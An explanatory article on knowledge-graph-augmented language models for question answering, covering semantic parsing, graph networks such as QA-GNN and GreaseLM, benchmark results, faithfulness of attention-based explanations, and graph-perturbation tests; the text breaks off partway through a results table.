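# Combining language models with knowledge graphs to answer questions: accuracy and inspectable reasoning

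## What knowledge graphs are and what they were expected to add to language models

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes represent things such as people, cities or diseases, and its links represent named relations between them. A language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Since about 2019, researchers have combined the two in systems that answer questions. They hoped the graph would supply facts the model lacked and let people see how the system reached its answer.

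*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase "knowledge graph" back to at least 1972 and its present use to Google, which announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Definitions still conflict. The paper broadly defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations as links.

### Entities, relations, triples and hops

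Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Canberra, capital of, Australia). The subject and object are entities. The drawing below uses facts from the worked example in *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system where a language model searches a knowledge graph.

```
Australian Capital Territory
    ^
    | territory
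    |
Canberra --- capital of ---> Australia --- prime minister ---> Anthony Albanese
```

A hop is one step along a link. "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" takes one hop. "Who is the prime minister of the country whose capital is Canberra?" takes two, and the two connected triples form a reasoning path from an entity in the question to the answer. *A Survey on Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) classifies multi-hop questions as one kind of complex question. The other kinds put constraints on a relation or need arithmetic.

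Hogan and colleagues explain that people who build a knowledge graph represent incomplete information by leaving out the link. Someone looking at the graph therefore cannot tell whether Australia has no governing party or whether no one has entered the party.

Four graphs recur in this research. Freebase is a general encyclopedic graph that volunteers built, last released in August 2015. Wikidata is also general, and volunteers still extend it. ConceptNet holds commonsense facts about everyday things, such as (ice, HasProperty, cold). The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) holds biomedical concepts and the relations between them. They differ greatly in size. The question-answering system in *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used a version of ConceptNet with 799,273 nodes and about 2.5 million links, and a medical graph, assembled from part of UMLS and a drug database, with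 9,958 nodes and 44,561 links.

### What a language model stores in its parameters

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that determine its output. Whatever the model can state about the world without looking anything up comes from these numbers, and researchers call it parametric knowledge. Unlike in a graph, the fact about Canberra is not stored in any single place among the parameters. *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes this knowledge as implicit and therefore hard for people to interpret or validate.

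A language model's answer can be false or out of date. Pan and colleagues give the example that a model might say Einstein discovered gravity in 1687, a fluent but false statement known as a hallucination. Answers can be out of date because the training text stops at some point. Albanese became prime minister of Australia in May 2022, so a model whose training text ends in 2021 would name his predecessor, Scott Morrison. Developers must train the model further or give it the new fact some other way, whereas an editor can correct a knowledge graph by replacing one triple.

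The model also cannot cite a source from memory. Its parameters keep no record of which document a given fact came from, so any reference it writes unaided is generated text, as likely to be wrong as the rest. Pan and colleagues make the same criticism of the step-by-step explanations that models write for their own answers.

Knowledge graphs and language models looked complementary because their weaknesses are nearly opposite. Graphs are costly to build and always incomplete, and Yasunaga and colleagues add that they can be noisy, whereas language models cover a wide range of knowledge.

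### Semantic parsing

The older way of questioning a graph did not rely on a model's memory for the facts. In semantic parsing a program translates the question into a formal query, and a database runs the query. For knowledge graphs the usual query language is SPARQL. With readable names in place of the database's identifiers, the two-hop question about Canberra becomes:

```
SELECT ?person
WHERE {
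  Canberra   capital_of       ?country .
  ?country   prime_minister   ?person .
}
```

The words with question marks are variables. The database looks for triples that fit the first line and finds Australia for `?country`. It then looks for triples that fit the second line with Australia filled in, and returns the answer, Anthony Albanese.

Queries for real questions have the same structure but more conditions. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, had annotators write queries for thousands of questions that people had typed into a search engine. For "who voiced meg on family guy?", the query starts at the character Meg Griffin, moves to a node representing her appearance in a television programme, and then to the actor. Two constraints require the series to be Family Guy and the performance to be a voice role.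 Their parser assembled queries in the same order, starting with the main entity, then adding the chain of relations and the constraints, and scored each candidate by how well it matched the question.

Such a system is easy to inspect, because anyone who can read the query can see which facts the answer rests on. They can also see mistakes. For the question "what are the songs that justin bieber write?", one candidate query used the relation between an artist and his tracks instead of the one between a composer and his compositions. A query can also remain valid when the facts change, as Yih and colleagues observe of the question "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" However, the query does not show why the parser chose it over the other candidates, a choice made partly by a neural network.

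The method fails when the graph lacks a fact. Five annotators who knew Freebase well could not give complete queries for 1,073 of the 5,810 questions, or 18.5%. Some of these questions were very vague ("where did romans go?"), and for others Freebase was the wrong place to look. Even a clear question can fail, as in an example from Sun and colleagues that asks for the majority party in the country where Canberra is located. A language model picks sensible relations for the query, but the query fails because the graph has no "majority party" relation. In their own system, the model instead finds the triple that names Albanese as prime minister and supplies his party from its parametric knowledge. This produces an answer, but one that is harder to inspect, because the graph supports only the prime minister's name and not his party.

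Unexpected wording is the other common cause of failure. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, paid people to rephrase machine-written questions in natural English. In a sample of 100, 54% of the rephrasings used a synonym (such as "originate" for "start") and 22% reordered the words substantially. A parser must map every such variant to the one relation name the graph uses. Longer questions are harder to parse because each additional relation or entity multiplies the queries the parser has to consider.

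Results were middling even on mostly simple questions. The parser that Yih and colleagues trained on annotated queries returned exactly the right set of answers for 63.9% of the test questions, compared with 58.8% for the same parser trained on answers alone. They drew their questions from WebQuestions, where 84% of the questions are simple, according to *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020). Since 2023, language models have taken over much of the query writing.

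### Better accuracy and checkable reasoning

A language model with a graph attached was expected to answer more questions correctly than the model alone and to produce reasoning that people could check.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) stated both expectations early on in *KagNet*. They objected that nobody could tell how language models answered commonsense questions, and proposed a network that weighs paths in ConceptNet. It gives each path an attention weight, a learned number that sets how much the path counts. They wrote that these weights make the model "transparent and interpretable". Yasunaga and colleagues wrote that graphs were better suited to structured reasoning and "enable explainable predictions", for instance by providing reasoning paths. Sun and colleagues promised explicit paths that people could trace and edit when an answer was wrong.

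Recent papers describe the expected benefits of knowledge graphs in much the same words, although the systems have changed. *DAMR* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) credits graphs with "factual consistency, reasoning transparency, and answer reliability", and *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends them as verifiable sources that can reduce hallucination.

Checkable reasoning is harder to establish than accuracy. In semantic parsing, the answer comes from running a query, so a change to the query or the facts it uses changes the answer accordingly. In newer combined systems, a neural network typically receives the retrieved facts along with the question and produces the answer itself. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a retrieved path, which provides evidence, and an executable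 query, which combines the facts itself. Because a network may ignore the evidence it receives, the facts shown with an answer may be true and relevant but have played no part in producing it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that much of the literature confused the two, and that this was dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case.

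Suppose a system answers "Anthony Albanese" and displays the path from Canberra through Australia to his name. The path is a plausible explanation however the network produced the answer, but it is faithful only if the network used it to reach that answer. A perturbation test can help check this by changing, shuffling or removing graph facts and measuring whether the answers change. If the name stays the same after someone deletes the path, the network didn't need the path to produce it. The network may still have used the path when it was available and relied on parametric knowledge only after the deletion, so putting a different name into the triple is a more informative test.

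Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users make better decisions does not show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

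They also warn against assuming that any design, including attention weights, is inherently interpretable before someone has tested it. The claim for KagNet's attention weights rests on this assumption. They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, so they ask that faithfulness be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, applied the distinction to graphs. They argue that a faithful explanation is useful to a developer debugging a system even when it looks absurd, because the absurdity signals that something in the model needs fixing. Faithfulness is still difficult to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*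 (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### The main test sets

Most of the experiments use one or more of five collections of questions.

| Test set | Questions | Form | Usual graph | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | five choices | ConceptNet | "Where do adults use glue sticks?" (office) |
| OpenBookQA | 5,957 | four choices | ConceptNet | "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?" (a steel spoon) |
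| MedQA-USMLE | 12,723 | four choices | UMLS | the likeliest cause of a patient's symptoms |
| WebQSP | 4,737 | open answer | Freebase | "who voiced meg on family guy?" |
| ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) | 34,689 | open answer | Freebase | "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" |

How a benchmark's questions were written affects what a graph can contribute. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) gave crowd workers one concept from ConceptNet, such as river, and three others that the graph links to it by the same relation, such as waterfall, bridge and valley. For each of the three, the workers wrote a question that only that concept would answer. They then added a fourth option with the same relation to the first concept and made up a fifth. ConceptNet therefore links the question's main concept directly to at least four of the five options, so that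 link alone cannot identify the right one.

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduces OpenBookQA, a dataset that pairs each question with one of 1,326 elementary science facts. That fact is usually not enough to answer the question. To pick a steel spoon as the object that conducts heat, for example, one must know that metal conducts heat and that steel is a metal.

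MedQA-USMLE consists of practice and real questions for the United States medical licensing exam, which often give a full patient history and ask for the diagnosis or treatment. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, and the best method tested in that paper scored 36.7%. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) lists much higher scores since then, including 93.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 78.4% for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. A knowledge graph therefore has far less room to improve a strong model's score now than it had with a weak model in 2021.

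WebQSP is the set of questions for which Yih and colleagues obtained full queries. Talmor and Berant built CWQ by automatically adding conditions to WebQSP queries and having people put the results into natural English. About 45% of CWQ's questions chain one relation to another, 45% combine two conditions, and the rest ask for a comparison or an extreme. One asks which city is the birthplace of the author of *Without End* and also hosted Euro 2012. In Talmor and Berant's worked solution, the search for the author returns both Adam Zagajewski, who wrote the book, and Ken Follett, who wrote *World Without End*. Zagajewski was born in Lviv and Follett in Cardiff, and only Lviv hosted matches, so the Euro 2012 condition rules out Follett.

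Researchers usually score WebQSP and CWQ by Hits@1, the share of questions for which a system's first answer is among the accepted ones. The accepted answers came from running the queries on Freebase, so a system with the full graph has every accepted answer, including any that Freebase recorded wrongly. This makes both sets much easier for graph-based systems than an ordinary user's questions would be, since nearly a fifth of the original search-engine questions had no usable query.

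## Graph networks attached to a language model, 2019–2022

In most work with graphs on the three multiple-choice test sets between 2019 and 2022, researchers took a language model, attached a second network that processes part of a knowledge graph, and trained the two to pick the right option. The best-known systems are KagNet (2019), MHGRN (2020), QA-GNN (2021) and GreaseLM (2022).

These systems used small language models to choose among answer options rather than write answers. BERT and its successor RoBERTa learn by filling in words hidden from a text, and they turn any passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Researchers then fine-tune the model, training it further on questions with known answers, so that a small scoring network can tell right options from wrong ones by their vectors. QA-GNN, including its language model, has about 360 million parameters.

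No system in this group reached 40% on MedQA-USMLE, where recent language models score far higher. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, still includes the MedQA-USMLE questions.

### From a question to a scored option

To answer a multiple-choice question, the systems pair the question with each option, score each pair separately for plausibility, and return the option with the highest score.

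To score a pair, a system first looks for entities that the text mentions. Lin and colleagues, who built KagNet, matched word sequences against the names of ConceptNet's nodes, with a few rules for word forms and very common words. Such matching is crude. In "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", simple matching finds the useful nodes "watch_tv" and "pain", but also "sort", which is irrelevant, and "close", which could mean near or shut.

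The system then retrieves a subgraph. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MHGRN, illustrates this with a question about a child sitting at a desk. The question and its correct answer, "schoolroom", mention the entities child, sit, desk and schoolroom. ConceptNet links child to classroom by the relation AtLocation, and classroom to schoolroom by Synonym. MHGRN keeps every mentioned entity and adds every entity on a two-hop path between two of them, so classroom enters the subgraph although the text never mentions it. QA-GNN and GreaseLM use the same rule.

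Next, the language model turns the text of the pair into one vector, and the graph network turns the subgraph into another. A small final network computes the score from the two vectors. Training adjusts the parameters of the whole system so that the correct option scores higher than the others.

In this design, the text vector goes straight into the final step, so a system can answer many questions correctly even if its graph contributes nothing. The subgraph also depends on the answer option. Some options have many short connections to the question and others have few, and Lin and colleagues noted that shorter and denser connections could make an option more plausible. A network might therefore gain accuracy from the number of connections retrieved, regardless of the facts they represent.

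### KagNet and MHGRN

For each pair of a question entity and an option entity, KagNet collects the connecting paths of up to three hops and discards the least reliable third, scoring each path by how well its triples fit patterns learned from the rest of ConceptNet. One network then adjusts each entity's vector to its surroundings in the subgraph, ignoring relation types. A second network processes each path triple by triple, including the relations. KagNet applies attention weights first to the paths and then to the entity pairs.

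On the official CommonsenseQA test, KagNet on top of BERT-large scored 58.9%, against 56.7% for BERT-large alone and 88.9% for people. The gain almost vanished when Lin and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a better language model. On the development questions, which researchers use to compare versions of a system before the final test, KagNet raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 77.47% to 77.56%. Lin and colleagues suspected that fine-tuned RoBERTa had already reached the limit the data allowed, partly because of biases in how the workers wrote the questions. They also reported that KagNet could choose the opposite of the right answer when a question contained a negation, because the step that links words to entities ignores "not".

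KagNet also scales badly, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Feng and colleagues designed MHGRN, the multi-hop graph relation network, to avoid listing every path. MHGRN is a graph neural network, in which every node has a vector and each layer recomputes that vector from messages, which are vectors computed from other nodes. An ordinary layer passes messages one hop, but a layer of MHGRN passes them along paths of several hops. It adds up the messages with an algorithm that reuses partial sums, so it doesn't have to handle each path separately.

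Each path in MHGRN has an attention weight that depends on the question text, the relations along the path and whether its end nodes come from the question or the answer option. Part of the weight depends on which relation follows which. Feng and colleagues argued that without this part, the network might favour chains that make no sense, such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf. Once the system has chosen an option, a program can recover the path with the largest weight and show it as evidence. Feng and colleagues did this for two questions that the system had answered correctly.

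RoBERTa-large scored 68.69% on CommonsenseQA by itself and 71.11% with MHGRN attached. With two older graph networks in the same comparison, it scored 68.41% and 68.59%, slightly worse than with no graph. MHGRN's accuracy stopped improving when paths grew longer than three hops, perhaps because long chains in ConceptNet contain too much noise.

### QA-GNN puts the question into the graph

In KagNet and MHGRN, the text influences how the network weighs the graph, but the graph doesn't change the representation of the text before the final step. Yasunaga and colleagues thought this limited the systems on questions that need careful reading, such as those with a negation, and that the subgraphs contained too much irrelevant material. QA-GNN addresses both problems.

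QA-GNN adds a context node to the subgraph for the question and answer option together. This node starts with the language model's vector for that text. QA-GNN links it to every entity that the question or option mentions, using one new relation for question entities and another for option entities, so messages can travel from the text into the graph and back.

To deal with irrelevant nodes, QA-GNN scores each node's relevance. It adds the node's name after the question and answer option, then uses the probability that the language model assigns to the name as the score. A node such as "river bank" should get a low score when the question is about a different kind of bank. Subgraphs average more than 400 nodes when the search goes out three hops, and QA-GNN keeps only the 200 nodes with the highest scores. Each remaining node's score becomes one of its features.

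The graph was meant to supply facts that the language model lacks, but relevance scoring uses the same kind of model to filter the graph. An entity that the model does not associate with the question gets a low score, even if a triple in the graph makes that entity essential to the answer. Yasunaga and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

### Message passing and attention

QA-GNN then runs a graph neural network over the subgraph and the context node. It builds on Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, who let a network learn different weights for different neighbours of a node. Suppose that node *s* is sending a message to node *t*. Each layer computes the following:

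```
message from s to t:    m_st = f_m(h_s, u_s, r_st)
raw score:              γ_st = (q_s · k_t) / √D
attention weight:       α_st = exp(γ_st) / Σ_t' exp(γ_st')
new vector of t:        h_t(new) = f_n( Σ_s α_st m_st ) + h_t(old)
```

The vector `h` is a node's current state, and `u` encodes its type: context node, question entity, option entity or other. The vector `r_st` encodes the relation between the two nodes and the type of each. `f_m` and `f_n` are small functions whose parameters the system learns, and `D` is the length of the vectors.

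The network computes `q_s` from the sender's state, type and relevance score, and `k_t` from the same three inputs for the receiver plus the relation. The raw score is the product of these two vectors, scaled by the square root of `D`, and measures how well they match. The third line turns raw scores into weights, using a sum over every node to which *s* sends a message, including *s* itself.

If a source node has three targets with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first target receives its message at about two thirds of full strength, and the third at less than a tenth.

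In QA-GNN, the weights on a source's outgoing links add up to one, but the weights on a target's incoming links need not. If a source's strongest link gives a target a weight of 0.67 and a second source gives the same target 0.90, the incoming weights total 1.57, and the second source may well influence the target more. A weight describes how a source divides its output, so it can't be read as the share of the target's new vector that came from that source.

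In the last line, the receiver sums its weighted messages, passes the sum through `f_n` and adds the result to its old vector. QA-GNN repeats these steps over five layers. Yasunaga and colleagues explain that five layers let information travel one step from the context node into the graph, three hops between entities, and one step back.

QA-GNN's starting node vectors also come from text. For ConceptNet, it reuses vectors from Feng and colleagues, who rewrote each triple as a sentence, fed the sentences to BERT-large and averaged the vectors at each entity's mentions. Even the graph side of QA-GNN therefore begins with a language model's representation of the facts.

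After the fifth layer the system scores the option:

```
p(option | question) ∝ exp( MLP( z_LM, z_GNN, g ) )
```

`z_LM` is the language model's vector for the text, `z_GNN` is the final vector of the context node, and `g` is a summary vector pooled from all the entity nodes. `MLP` is a small network that turns the three into one number, and ∝ means the system rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the options add up to one. Training adjusts the language model and the graph network together.

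Yasunaga and colleagues separately argued that a graph network of this kind can reason. They trained QA-GNN to answer formal queries on part of Freebase, such as one for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. The right answer was among the system's top three in 40% of cases, compared with 15% for a language model without the graph network. The network can evidently learn to use a graph when the answer depends on it, but this result may not carry over to questions in ordinary English, which a language model can often answer without a graph.

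### Accuracy on the three test sets

The organisers of CommonsenseQA keep the official test answers secret and score submissions only every two weeks. Lin and colleagues therefore set aside 1,241 of the training questions as an in-house test, and the later papers used the same questions. In the table, the language model is RoBERTa-large for CommonsenseQA, AristoRoBERTa for OpenBookQA and SapBERT for MedQA-USMLE. AristoRoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa that also receives relevant science facts as text, and SapBERT is a biomedical model. The GreaseLM figures come from *GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022).

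| System | CommonsenseQA, in-house test (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | MedQA-USMLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Language model alone | 68.69 | 78.40 | 37.2 |
| With KagNet | 69.01 | – | – |
| With MHGRN | 71.11 | 80.6 | – |
| With QA-GNN | 73.41 | 82.77 | 38.0 |
| With GreaseLM | 74.2 | 84.8 | 38.5 |

The CommonsenseQA result is the strongest. QA-GNN beat RoBERTa-large by 4.7 points, or about 59 of the 1,241 questions. The standard deviation across training runs was less than one point, so random variation in training does not explain the lead. The gap was similar on the official test, 76.1% against 72.1%.

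The baseline needs some caution, because changes in how researchers trained the language model could move its score by about as much as adding the graph did. On the development questions, QA-GNN scored 76.54% and RoBERTa-large alone scored 73.07%, both trained on the in-house set of 8,500 questions. Lin and colleagues had earlier reported 77.47% on the same questions for RoBERTa without a graph, using the official training set, which also includes the 1,241 questions left out of the in-house set.

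CommonsenseQA also suits these systems unusually well, because most of its answer options come from ConceptNet, the graph these systems consult. A worker made up one wrong option for each question, and that option may have no link to the question's main concept. A network could learn to treat a missing link as a sign of a wrong answer, which would raise its accuracy without any reasoning over facts. By 2020 the official leaderboard no longer listed models that used ConceptNet, and Feng and colleagues had to get their comparison figures from the organisers.

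The published gain for QA-GNN on OpenBookQA was too large. Yasunaga and colleagues reported 70.58% accuracy for QA-GNN with RoBERTa-large and 64.80% for RoBERTa-large alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, checked the experiment logs and found that the best version of each trained QA-GNN model had been chosen by its score on the test questions, when it should have been chosen on the development questions. With the correct selection, three runs scored 70.20%, 64.80% and 68.40%, a mean of 67.80%. Wang and colleagues called the error small, but correcting it cuts the gain roughly in half, to 3.0 points, and the worst run only matched the average for RoBERTa-large alone.

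The OpenBookQA test has only 500 questions, so the 4.4 points that QA-GNN added to AristoRoBERTa amount to 22 questions. Mihaylov and colleagues had found that all of their trained baselines without outside knowledge got the same 172 test questions right, often because the correct option contained a word close in meaning to one in the question. Supplying facts as text raised accuracy more than supplying them as a graph, since AristoRoBERTa without a graph scored 13.6 points more than RoBERTa-large without one. UnifiedQA, a much larger language model with 11 billion parameters and no graph, reached 87.2%, higher than all the graph systems.

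On MedQA-USMLE the graph made little difference. QA-GNN scored 38.0%, compared with 37.2% for SapBERT alone, and both scores were closer to random guessing (25%) than to a typical exam pass mark. Zhang and colleagues later tested another biomedical language model, PubMedBERT, without a graph. It also scored 38.0%, so changing the language model helped as much as adding the graph. Zhang and colleagues advised against using such systems for real clinical prediction.

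### Negation

Yasunaga and colleagues based their strongest claim about reasoning on questions that contain words such as "no", "not" or "unlikely". On those questions from the in-house test, RoBERTa-large alone and KagNet both scored 54.2%, MHGRN scored 54.8% and QA-GNN scored 58.8%. When they removed the links between QA-GNN's context node and the entities, its score fell to 55.1%, close to MHGRN's. They took this as a sign that exchanging messages between text and graph helps the system handle negation.

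QA-GNN improved on RoBERTa-large by about as much on negated questions (4.6 points) as on the whole test (4.7). MHGRN gained 2.4 points on the whole test but only 0.6 on negated questions, which supports the claim that QA-GNN reasons well about negation. But QA-GNN still scored 14.6 points lower on negated questions than overall, about the same gap as RoBERTa-large's 14.5. The graph seems to have helped with negated questions about as much as with any others, which is a weaker result than the claim about negation.

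The number of negated questions is also small. Yasunaga and colleagues do not say how many their test contains, but Zhang and colleagues found 83 among the 1,221 development questions. RoBERTa-large answered about 53 of those correctly, QA-GNN about 55 and GreaseLM about 58. If the in-house test has a similar share, QA-GNN's 4.6-point gain on its negated questions amounts to about four questions.

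### Removing parts of QA-GNN

Yasunaga and colleagues used the CommonsenseQA development questions for their ablations, which measure how much accuracy a system loses when one component is removed. The complete system scored 76.54% on these questions.

| Change to QA-GNN | Development accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (complete system) | 76.54 |
| No links between context node and entities | 74.81 |
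| Context node linked to every node | 76.38 |
| No relevance score | 75.56 |
| No node types in messages and attention | 75.41 |
| No relations in messages and attention | 75.61 |
| Three layers instead of five | 75.53 |
| Seven layers instead of five | 75.96 |

Disconnecting QA-GNN's context node from the graph lowered accuracy more than any other ablation. The relevance score raised accuracy by about one percentage point overall, and from 71.5% to 73.5% on test questions that mention more than ten entities.

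Removing relation types from QA-GNN lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network still received the links between entities, but it could no longer distinguish "is capable of" from "is the opposite of". RoBERTa-large alone scored 73.07% on these questions, so QA-GNN kept almost three quarters of its advantage over RoBERTa-large without relation types.

None of these ablations changed or replaced the facts in the graph, so they don't show whether the content of the triples mattered. Later in 2021, Wang and colleagues cast doubt on its importance with a far simpler network that does little more than count links and scored 74.48% on the in-house test.

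### Attention weights read as an explanation

Yasunaga and colleagues wrote that one could extract QA-GNN's reasoning process from its attention weights. Their method searches from the context node along links with high weights, always following the most promising link next.

In Yasunaga and colleagues' main example, the question mentions an elevator and a basement, and the right answer is "office building". The search finds high weights from the context node to "elevator" and "basement", from both of those to "building", and from "building" to "office building". A person might well give the same reasons. In another example, about a crab, they searched from both the question and the answer option, and the searches met at "sea" and "ocean", which connect "crab" to "salt water". They presented these branching structures as an advance over earlier systems, which could show only single paths.

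The evidence for reading the weights this way is two examples that the researchers selected. They did not report how often the strongest links formed a sensible chain, or whether the chains looked less sensible when the answer was wrong. They also did not remove "building" from the graph to see if the answer changed. The design also gives reasons to doubt this reading. The final score uses the language model's text vector directly, and no attention weight over the graph measures what that vector contributed. Each weight is a share of what one node sends out, so a chain of high weights does not show that the node at its end got most of its information from that chain.

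The researchers came closer to a test with a question that asks what a round brush exemplifies when it is not used for hair. The options include "hair brush" and "art supply". In the first layer, the context node's weights were spread over the question's entities. By the last layer, the weight on "round brush" was high and the weight on "hair" was low, and QA-GNN correctly picked "art supply". When the researchers deleted "not", the weight on "hair" rose and the answer changed to "hair brush". When they kept "not" and replaced "hair" with "art", the weight on "art" was low and the model correctly answered "hair brush". RoBERTa on its own answered "hair brush" all three times.

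When the researchers edited the question, the weights and the answers changed together, which a single picture could not have shown. But they left the graph's facts alone, and the edit changed the language model's vector for the text. That vector feeds both the context node and the final score, so the text could have caused both changes. QA-GNN also failed on some edits. For a question about reading a dry book, it handled a "not" in either of two places but failed with a "not" in both.

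### GreaseLM

Zhang and colleagues objected that QA-GNN compresses the whole question into one vector before the graph network starts. The graph network cannot recover anything that vector leaves out, and its results cannot change how the language model represents individual words. Their model, GreaseLM, lets the graph network and the language model exchange information repeatedly while the language model is still processing the text.

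GreaseLM's version for CommonsenseQA uses RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers. The first 19 layers process only the text, and each of the last five is paired with a layer of a graph neural network. GreaseLM adds a token (a unit of text, like a word) to the start of the question, and adds a node to the graph that links to the entities the text mentions. The text and the graph exchange information only through the vectors of this token and this node. After each paired layer, a small network mixes the two vectors and returns an updated one to each side. In the next layer, the other tokens draw on the updated token and the entities draw on the updated node.

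GreaseLM's graph layers largely follow QA-GNN's, except in how they normalise the attention weights. GreaseLM divides by a sum over the nodes that send messages to a given target, so the weights arriving at that target add up to one and describe how it divides its attention among its neighbours.

GreaseLM scored 74.2% on the CommonsenseQA in-house test, 0.8 points above QA-GNN, but this gap was smaller than the variation between QA-GNN's own runs. On OpenBookQA, GreaseLM scored 84.8% and QA-GNN 82.8%, a difference of ten questions. Zhang and colleagues tested three biomedical language models on MedQA-USMLE, where GreaseLM added 1.3 points to SapBERT's accuracy, 0.5 to BioBERT's and 0.7 to PubMedBERT's. About 5% of the medical questions matched no entity in the graph, so the system answered those from the text alone.

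The GreaseLM paper also reports results on CommonsenseQA development questions sorted by features that should make them harder to read. On the 167 questions with a hedging word such as "sometimes" or "maybe", GreaseLM scored 78.4%, QA-GNN 76.0% and RoBERTa-large 70.7%. GreaseLM's lead over QA-GNN on these questions is four correct answers. The ablations give firmer support for the new design. Without the exchange of information between tokens and graph nodes, accuracy on all the development questions fell from 78.5% to 76.5%, which is QA-GNN's level.

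In another ablation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the entities' initial vectors with random numbers, and accuracy fell to 60.8%, far below the 73.1% of RoBERTa-large with no graph attached. The final step could in principle have learned to ignore the graph and rely on the text, but it did not, so a bad graph component can make the system less accurate than the language model alone. Vectors computed only from the graph's triples, by a standard method called TransE, brought accuracy back to 77.7%, within a point of the result with vectors that BERT had made from sentences.

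Like Yasunaga and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues presented attention weights as a way to inspect the model's reasoning. Their example is a question that includes the words "bug", "windshield" and "unlikely", and whose answer is "airplane". GreaseLM answered correctly, while QA-GNN chose "motor vehicle". In GreaseLM, the weight on "bug" rose in the middle layers and fell by the last, whereas in QA-GNN it kept rising. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the fall as a fitting response to "unlikely". They showed this for one question and did not test whether the change in weight caused the change in answer.

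## Tests of whether those models used the graph's content, 2020–2021

Yasunaga and colleagues removed components of QA-GNN one at a time but never changed the facts in the graph. Their results therefore fit two explanations of why a graph raises accuracy. The facts may be true and relevant, and the network may combine them roughly as a person would. Or the network may use a cruder signal, such as the number of links between the question and each option, which could raise accuracy even if the facts were nonsense.

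Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, replaced the facts in the graph with false ones and measured how much accuracy the trained systems lost. Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for the simplest network that could match QA-GNN's accuracy.

### Changing every link in the graph

Raman and colleagues tested MHGRN and the Relation Network (RN) on ConceptNet. RN turns the paths between the question and an answer option into vectors and combines them using attention weights. Both systems used BERT-base, a smaller language model than the RoBERTa-large used in later comparisons, so their scores are lower throughout.

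The researchers trained each system with the real graph, froze its parameters, altered every link in the graph, and ran the test questions again. People wrote ConceptNet's facts and can make sense of them, so a system that uses the facts as people do should answer less accurately when the facts stop making sense.

The table lists the five alterations. The last column gives made-up examples of what might become of the triple (child, AtLocation, classroom).

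| Alteration | What changes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | Links chosen at random exchange relations | (child, UsedFor, classroom) |
| Relation replacement | Each link gets the relation that a scoring program rates least likely for its two entities | (child, Causes, classroom) |
| Rewiring | Each link gets a new second entity, one that the first entity had no link to | (child, AtLocation, volcano) |
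| Deletion | All links disappear except ten | no link |
| Trained policy | A program trained by trial and error chooses the new relation | (child, NotDesires, classroom) |

The policy was trained to find a false graph on which the system still worked. It had to make the graph as unlike the original as possible, and it earned a higher reward the closer the system's predictions came to the right answers.

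To check how false the altered graphs were, Raman and colleagues used a program that estimates how likely a triple is to belong in ConceptNet. On CommonsenseQA, triples in the real graph averaged 0.94. The average fell to 0.33 with relation replacement and to about 0.32 with the trained policy. Relation swapping only reduced it to 0.83, probably because a few relations are so common that many swaps change little.

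### Accuracy with the altered graphs

The two test sets gave very different results. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs. "No graph" means BERT-base trained by itself.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Real graph | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
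| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
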